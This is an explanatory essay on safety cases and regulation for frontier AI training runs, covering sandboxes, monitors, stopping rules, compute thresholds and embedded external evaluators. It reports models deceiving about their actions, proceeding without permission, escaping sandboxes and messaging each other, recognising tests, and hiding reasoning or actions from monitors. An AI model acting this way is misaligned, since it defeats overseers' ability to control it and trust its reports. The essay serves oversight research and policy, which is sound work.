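A safety case starts with the claim it has to support. The claim should specify a harm, a period and a probability, because "the model is safe" is too vague to test. For example, a developer might claim that during the training run, the chance that the model breaks into anyone else's computers is below 1 in 1,000. The developer would need separate claims for other harms, such as theft of the model's weights. Anthropic writes that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, though a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible. It expects a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

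Next, the developer describes the setting: the starting model, the tasks, the tools, the number of copies, the network connections and the people who can access the weights. The description should also include how the company uses the model's output, because if another team uses the half-trained model to write or grade training data, a fault could spread to models that the safety case does not cover. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to be able to trace such uses and undo their effects, according to 卜.

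If engineers connect a new service halfway through the run, they have changed the setting and need to revise the case.

### Four arguments and their evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Few people would rely on AI advisers today. For a training run, it helps to divide control into containment and monitoring.

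| Claim | Evidence the developer could offer | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | Tests in which engineers try hard to get the best possible performance from it | The run itself teaches the ability |
| The sandbox will contain it | Attacks on the sandbox by people and by strong models | A way out that nobody tested |
| Staff would notice and stop it in time | Staged attacks, replays of past incidents, timed shutdown drills | Hidden reasoning, or a slow decision |
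| It would not try | Tests of whether it cheats, lies or exceeds its instructions when it has the chance | It recognises the tests, or training changes its behaviour |

A model that cannot hack needs little containment, but a test before the imagined run would show little about the model at the end, because training meant to improve programming may also improve hacking. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra cannot hack, because Astra has already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The same kind of argument could still work for other dangers or for smaller models.

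Containment is easier to test directly. OpenAI's guidelines recommend using checkpoints from the frontier run itself to attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of the internet (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*). This makes sense because the model in training may be a better hacker than any finished one, but the test also lets it practise on real infrastructure. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance advising developers to use AI attackers only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). They also suggested planting "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not be.

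The monitoring argument depends mainly on whether staff have time to detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the model before it does serious damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) allows the monitoring system up to 30 minutes to issue an alert. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts when the alert is issued. A safety case that relied on these limits would therefore have to show that an escaped model could do little harm in an hour.

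OpenAI has some evidence that its monitors are fast enough. When it replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, its expanded system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, Business Today reported. But OpenAI built the expanded system after the attack, when it already knew what the system would have to detect. A new attack designed by someone who had not worked on the monitors would be a harder test.

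The developer can also argue that the model would not try to escape. Engineers can give it impossible tasks to see whether it cheats, and they can penalise it in training for exploiting flaws in the tasks. But before the run, engineers can test only the starting model, and millions of episodes that reward finishing the task could teach it to cut corners.

Combining these arguments helps most when they would fail for different reasons. A model that becomes much better at hacking could defeat several at once, since it would have the dangerous ability, a better chance of leaving the sandbox and perhaps a way to disable the monitors. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement on current practice, but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also distrusts lists of risks,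 because a developer could address every risk listed and still miss one that nobody had thought of.

### If-then commitments and conditions for stopping

The model changes during the run, so the safety case needs rules for how the developer will respond. Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches a certain threshold of dangerous capability, the developer will delay its work until certain safeguards are in place.

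A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example. If a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

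The storage condition is hard to apply during training because by the time a test detects the ability, the developer already has the model on its servers. The Carnegie primer therefore concludes that the developer would probably have to pause at warning signs, before the model reached the threshold. In the imagined run, the rule could be to stop training if a checkpoint completes half the steps of a realistic network intrusion, and to resume only after the sandboxes have withstood a new round of attacks.

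People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks AI will never help terrorists build weapons loses almost nothing by accepting it.

Both halves of the rule need to be specific. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Reuters found that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Anthropic says it will postpone its next pretraining run beyond January if it judges its safety and security improvements insufficient, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Outsiders could check that promise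 only if Anthropic said beforehand which improvements would be sufficient.

For the imagined run, the developer could promise to stop if:

- a checkpoint reaches the hacking limit;
- the model recognises more than a set share of its tests;
- a monitor breaks down or the model tampers with it;
- the model tries to leave the sandbox more often than the safety case assumed.

The last condition is the easiest to neglect, because an attempt that the sandbox blocks does no damage. thezvi wants OpenAI to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. He is right, because the safety case depends on an estimate of how often the model will make such attempts. The US agencies advise the developer to check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls all work before restarting.

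### Forecasts and checkpoints

Before pretraining, developers can forecast how well a model will predict text more accurately than they can forecast its capabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity, the measure Pachocki wants the industry to use, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

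In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts the loss on the company's main test data at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Once the loss fell below 0.8, OpenAI's models acquired what he calls transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those values. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

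The loss also misses most of what happens in post-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. But according to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity.

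Tests of the previous model are a better guide to the new model's abilities than to its behaviour. If the last model could break into a server, the developer should assume the next one can too, but it should not assume that good behaviour will carry over. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to press ahead without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to make better models from the same base model with more reinforcement learning, so it evidently thinks post-training can change such behaviour a great deal.

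Only tests of checkpoints can show what a run has done to the model. OpenAI's original framework called for tests at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports frequent tests with evidence that one important ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A developer that tested at every doubling would test at least twice during such a change, while one that tested only at every fivefold increase might not detect it until it was complete.

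Compute is a poorer guide in reinforcement learning, where a fairly small run can teach a model a new skill. The imagined developer could instead test the model after every million episodes. Permission to start would cover only the first million, and permission for each further million would depend on the results at the previous checkpoint.

### How much do clean tests prove?

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much testing the imagined run would need. The developer gives the model 3,000 independent tests in which it could try to leave the sandbox, and it never tries.

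If the model makes an attempt with probability *p* in each test, the chance of seeing no attempts in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound, the highest *p* still reasonably compatible with seeing no attempts, is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 tests with no attempts, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

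That sounds reassuring until one applies it to the whole run:

1. Over 10 million episodes, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 attempts.
2. Suppose the sandbox fails to stop 1 attempt in 10,000.
3. The expected number of escapes is 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. The true rate of attempts could be much lower than 0.1%, or even zero, but the developer cannot establish that with 3,000 tests. To reduce the expected number of escapes to 1 in 1,000, as the top claim requires, the developer would need 3 million clean tests, almost a third as many as there are episodes in the run. The developer would also need evidence that the sandbox fails only 1 time in 10,000, which by the same rule means 30,000 failed escape attempts by an attacker as skilled as the model.

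The multiplication also assumes that a model's chance of getting out is unrelated to how often it tries. Suppose the developer tests the sandbox equally often against the model from each of the run's ten stages. The model never gets out in the first nine stages and gets out once in 1,000 tries in the last, so the average is still 1 in 10,000. But suppose all 10,000 attempts during training come in the last stage, because the training that made the model a better hacker also taught it to take shortcuts. The expected number of escapes is then 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10, ten times what the developer would get by multiplying the averages.

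A safety case should use the sandbox's failure rate against the version of the model that is most likely to try to escape. Even that rate may understate the risk if copies of the model can communicate. Agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages, and an agent that finds a way out could tell hundreds of others this way.

### What the tests can miss

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. Suppose the hypothetical model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 300 tests provide evidence of how it would act in training. The upper bound on the rate of attempts rises to 1%, and with the original figure for the sandbox, the expected number of escapes rises from 1 to 10.

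Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that block further work, according to The Indian Express. This precaution is useful, but a model could recognise a test without showing it, so the measured rate may be too low. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable.

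Many monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If automated graders reward or punish that reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, so OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from them. Monitoring Astra's reasoning is still a challenge, according to OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, and Pachocki has suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as a milestone for the industry. A safety case that relies on readable reasoning should include tests at each checkpoint of whether the reasoning is still readable.

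Even with better measurements, developers would have no agreed level of acceptable risk. Amodei, quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the risks of AI can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, looked mainly at the first version of Anthropic's framework and criticised the lack of rigorous justification for the framework's numerical thresholds. The lack of past cases, which Karnofsky stresses, makes any number hard to defend.

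The people who write the safety case usually want the run to go ahead, and they can mislead readers without being dishonest. Suppose the team runs its 3,000 tests, sees one attempt to escape, retrains the model and repeats the same tests without a failure. It may then report that the rate of escape attempts is below 0.1%. But it has adjusted the model to those tests, so it would need to pass 3,000 new ones to justify the figure. A developer could reduce this problem by committing to its tests and pass mark before seeing any results, and by reporting every failed round.

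### Who bears the risk, and for what benefit?

Suppose the safety case succeeds, and everyone accepts that the imagined run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in at another organisation. Whether the developer may take that chance is still an ethical question. The organisations at risk have not agreed to it, and many would gain nothing from a model that writes better software.

Sean Heelan, a security researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks a developer should do reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee no interference with other businesses or public infrastructure. If that is hard, he thinks it is the developer's problem. thezvi would tolerate some interference if the company could easily pay for the damage and did so, but thinks the situation could be very different if the damage might be catastrophic.

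Heelan's standard would probably rule out every frontier reinforcement learning run, because no amount of testing can provide a guarantee. Society does not hold airlines to this standard, even though plane crashes occasionally harm people on the ground. But public authorities set the safety rules for airlines, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk to impose on others. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has written that whether to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks. A good safety case would help people judge the risks, but it does not cover the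 benefits.

Training runs that are equally safe can differ greatly in their benefits. One developer might want to train a model to design antibiotics, and another to train a companion chatbot that lonely users find harder to leave. If both used the same sandboxes and monitors and had the same test results, an engineer would have no reason to approve one and reject the other, but an ethics committee might have a good one.

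## Which projects should a rule cover?

A law that required a safety case or an ethics review before every training run would apply to a doctoral student adjusting a small model on a single chip. Legislators therefore need a trigger, which is a test for whether the duties apply to a project. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the model's abilities, the size of the developer and the type of research.

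| Trigger | How to measure it | When it is known | What it misses | What it covers needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations, estimated from the model's design or the chips used | Before the run | Small models that gain ability from reinforcement learning or long reasoning | Large models that have fallen behind |
| Measured capability | Tests, or how well the model predicts text | During or after the run | Abilities nobody tested for | Models that score well but pose little danger |
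| Size of the developer | Annual revenue or spending | Before the year's projects begin | Capable models from small companies | Harmless experiments at large companies |
| Type of research | The project's stated aims and methods | Before the project begins | Dangerous abilities that nobody intended | Small university studies |

The choice depends partly on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish models that go beyond what AI can already do from models above a fixed level of risk. A rule meant to catch surprises in new research should cover the leading models as they improve. A rule meant to prevent the theft of dangerous models should keep covering a model after better ones appear, because it is still dangerous.

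### Training compute

Training compute is an attractive criterion mainly because a developer has to plan it before a run starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that only a few companies can do frontier runs, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold places little burden on everyone else.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate for large language models:

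*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these *P* should be the number of active parameters.

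Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but just under the 10^26 in California's law.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At 50% of peak speed, about 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take 90 days to train this model. A regulator could in principle compare the two estimates, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent way to verify them.

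The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, which for this model gives a range of 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but California's threshold falls within it. California also counts post-training, so its law would apply if post-training made up 10% of the total, bringing the model to about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. Whether the law applies could therefore depend on post-training plans that the developer has not settled when pretraining begins.

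Regulators also have to decide what counts as training. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computing used to generate all 100. It does not count failed experiments whose results the developer discards, exploratory research that only adds to the staff's knowledge, or the training of a "parent" model whose answers the developer uses to train a smaller one. A company could therefore train a huge model for internal use and sell a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The parent model would also fall outside the rules if the AI Act turned out not to cover internal deployment.

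Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching the model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.07 × 10^25 after two. A few weeks into the third year, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

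A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is close to a widely used estimate from 2024, in which Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so the example model could take anywhere from 16 months to almost four years to fall below the threshold. Their data ended in 2023, and progress may have sped up since. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would take the model below the threshold in about 20 months. In late 2026, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Threefold is therefore a reasonable assumption, but it may be too low.

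Developers also keep spending more on training, which pushes less advanced models above the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

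Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer advanced, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones. The AI Act allows both problems to be corrected case by case. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it knows about the model and the model is capable enough.

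Reinforcement learning weakens the measure further because it can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP.

Models can also do better if they use more computing when answering a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The reduction would vary between tasks. None of the thresholds the paper surveys includes computing used to answer questions.

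*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, which is the computing used when the model runs. If the weights were equal, ten times more inference compute would offset ten times less training compute. This sum is probably a better guide to what a model can do than training compute alone, but it is hard to apply before training because the developer can decide later how much inference compute to use. A company that keeps its best model for internal research can afford to run it for a very long time on each problem.

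### Measured capability

A rule based on capability would avoid many of these problems, because it would apply regardless of how a model became dangerous. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework says a capability threshold may make sense as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

But a developer can test a model only once some version of it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a bad result triggers legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the tests, but it would then need another criterion for who must run them.

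In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on perplexity in an attempt to find a measure that is available earlier. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. OpenAI's published scores are the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. Perplexity itself fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.2 for the company's recent models.

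Developers can track a model's perplexity throughout pretraining. Perplexity also reflects more efficient training, because a better method lowers it even with the same amount of compute. It is therefore a better trigger than compute for pretraining, if regulators can compare scores from different companies.

In OpenAI's post on perplexity, Pachocki acknowledges that comparing perplexity across developers is difficult because they train on different mixtures of data and use different test sets. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's internal code. A model trained on less code could score worse on this measure while being just as good at biology.

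Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes of text and its model has a loss of 0.8 per token, while another's tokens average five bytes and its model has a loss of 1.0 per token. Both models have a loss of 0.2 per byte, so they predict the text equally well, but a rule for models with a loss below 0.9 per token would cover only the first.

In one direct comparison, Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, similar to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to thezvi. The comparison was possible because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called that access a special case and suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte instead. This would allow comparisons between models that use different tokens, but regulators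 would still need a shared test set that developers had not trained on.

Pachocki lists other problems with perplexity besides its failure to capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It does not measure a task anyone cares about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and as models approach it, small improvements could bring large gains in ability. Regulators therefore could not assume that equal improvements in the score meant equal increases in danger. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

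A legal limit would also give developers who wanted to avoid it a reason to leave out training data resembling the test, which would worsen a model's score without making it much less capable at anything else. OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity "alongside other evaluations" is therefore sensible, but somebody would still have to choose those evaluations.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate AI companies rather than models. They compare AI to banking, where a failure in a company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American regulators supervise the whole bank. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs individually because a drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory.

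One sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow companies' budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of large developers changes slowly. A company-wide rule can also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as a saboteur on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

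A company-wide rule works particularly well for automated AI research. Suppose a large model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a successor below the compute threshold. A company-wide rule would still cover the developer, whereas a compute rule would leave lawyers arguing over whether the large model's requirements should also apply to the successor.

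One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious. Another objection is that small companies might eventually build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan think large developers would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

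Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combines both approaches. It would cover developers that build models using more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic's earlier proposal had a revenue threshold of around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the company has since turned the framework into a draft federal bill.

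These thresholds could exempt a serious competitor. If a start-up with no revenue spent $900 million in a year and trained the 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, neither Anthropic's proposal nor Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover it, although the model would be far above the EU's threshold. The simplest remedy is to cover any developer that passes a high compute threshold, however little it earns or spends.

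A regulator also can't use a company-wide trigger to decide which projects to review. A large developer may run thousands of small experiments a year, and reviewing them all would be pointless. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures, plus extra ones before decisions likely to substantially increase capability or risk. That works for transparency, but a rule requiring projects to pass review before training would still need a way to identify those decisions, so it would again have to rely on compute or capability forecasts.

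### The type of research

A rule could instead list sensitive topics or methods, such as training models to deceive, improving their ability to hack or letting them design their successors. This approach suits ethical review best, because the harm to people in an experiment depends little on the size of the model. The Zurich researchers who deceived Reddit users had a far smaller budget than a frontier developer, so a rule for large developers would not have applied to them.

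The same breadth is a serious problem for safety requirements. Suppose a doctoral student downloads a model with 7 billion parameters and trains it to lie, using 10 million tokens, to test a lie detector. The training takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 24 million times less than the EU's threshold. The student's model can't do much harm, but a rule on deceptive models would treat the project like a similar one at OpenAI.

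A rule based on methods would cover even more projects. University groups routinely use reinforcement learning to control robots and play games, so a rule that covered all of it would overwhelm any regulator. But a narrow list would be easy to avoid, because a company could describe a project that improves hacking as ordinary software training, and might do so honestly. Reviewers also disagree about which projects are sensitive. For example, the two NeurIPS committees flagged almost entirely different papers.

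### Exemptions for universities and small developers

Legislators can exempt small projects by setting a high enough threshold. The Commission did this when it chose 10^23 FLOP as its guide to which models count as general-purpose. It raised the number after the public consultation because academic groups and other non-commercial researchers had trained the smaller models among its examples purely for research.

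Some proposals set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares plans for international agreements, including one by Scher that would require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 FLOP. A university group with 16 H100 chips could reach that in about two weeks. Such a low threshold might make sense for enforcing a worldwide halt to AI development, but in a rule meant only to review frontier research, it would heavily burden academics.

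In the EU, people who modify somebody else's model generally take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. This threshold exempts most university researchers, but also anyone who strips a model's safeguards, since that can take very little computing. A separate exemption frees open-source developers from some documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

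A blanket exemption for universities would be easy to administer, but a company could exploit it by paying a university laboratory to do its most sensitive experiments. A similar gap arose when Cornell's review board left Facebook's experiment unreviewed because the company had run it. Judging a project by what it uses would be safer. A student with a downloaded 7-billion-parameter model could go ahead without a safety case, while a professor who wanted to train a frontier developer's unreleased model to deceive would have to meet the same containment rules as the developer's own staff.

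## Who should do the review, and what should the public be told?

The people who know most about a training run work for the company that wants to do it. Outside reviewers have less reason to approve a risky run, but they rely on the company for most of their information about it.

| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company committee | Low | Highest, especially on the company's own systems | Complete | Minutes to days | Yes, if the company's leaders respect it |
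| Embedded evaluators | Moderate, because the developer chooses them | High on alignment and monitoring | Close to an employee's at best | Weeks to months | None, though they can publish |
| Licensed private auditors | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Scarce, because the market hardly exists | Whatever the law requires | Weeks to months | None, unless a regulator acts on their findings |
| Government institute | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Good at testing, but must compete for staff | Mostly voluntary so far | Weeks | Only if a law grants it |
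| Mixed ethics board | High if the company doesn't appoint it | Good on harm to people, poor on network security | Mostly documents | Weeks | Only if a law grants it |

Only a company committee could respond to an alert within half an hour, so the company will have to keep responsibility for emergency stops, whoever else reviews the run. Its committee is a much worse choice for deciding whether the run should start, because its members' employer loses money if they refuse.

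Government institutes have shown that they can test models. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, and the testers got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. But Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the institutes tested a model that was nearly ready for release.

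Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests miss both harm during internal deployment and weaknesses in the company's monitors and procedures. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack supports both points.

A mixed ethics board would include engineers, lawyers, doctors and members of the public, like Stanford's panel but with legal powers. Britain has a similar body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Nobody there may do research on human embryos without its licence, and at least half of its members come from outside medicine and embryo research. An AI board could decide whether a project's benefits justify its risks, but it should leave testing the sandbox's security to experts in that work.

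### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the newest of the five, and companies have now tried them. Amodei promised them on 12 September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

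During the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. METR publicly asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that met much of what METR had asked for.

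Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

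The evaluators still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The architecture matters most for safety because, for example, a new design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would weaken every monitor that reads its chain of thought. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a real need, after an internal clearance (Clubic's account, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The METR team also can't discuss its work with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

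Other evaluators get less information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. A middle tier of evaluators would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, but he is right that six people will read only a fraction of what a developer produces. A small team can still find many faults, though it can't give much assurance that it has found them all. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher,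 David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a small version of this before making its promise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

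The terms were restrictive. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose what it had removed.

In November, OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. ITPro reported that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors.

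Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, under the terms quoted by thezvi. The limit on publication protects OpenAI from hearsay, but a true and embarrassing remark could go unreported.

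Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

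The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. The restrictions on Slack and conversations could matter a lot. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff might have missed the one team at OpenAI that noticed agents leaving each other messages before the Hugging Face attack. thezvi thinks Anthropic has fallen somewhat short too, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

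### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays?

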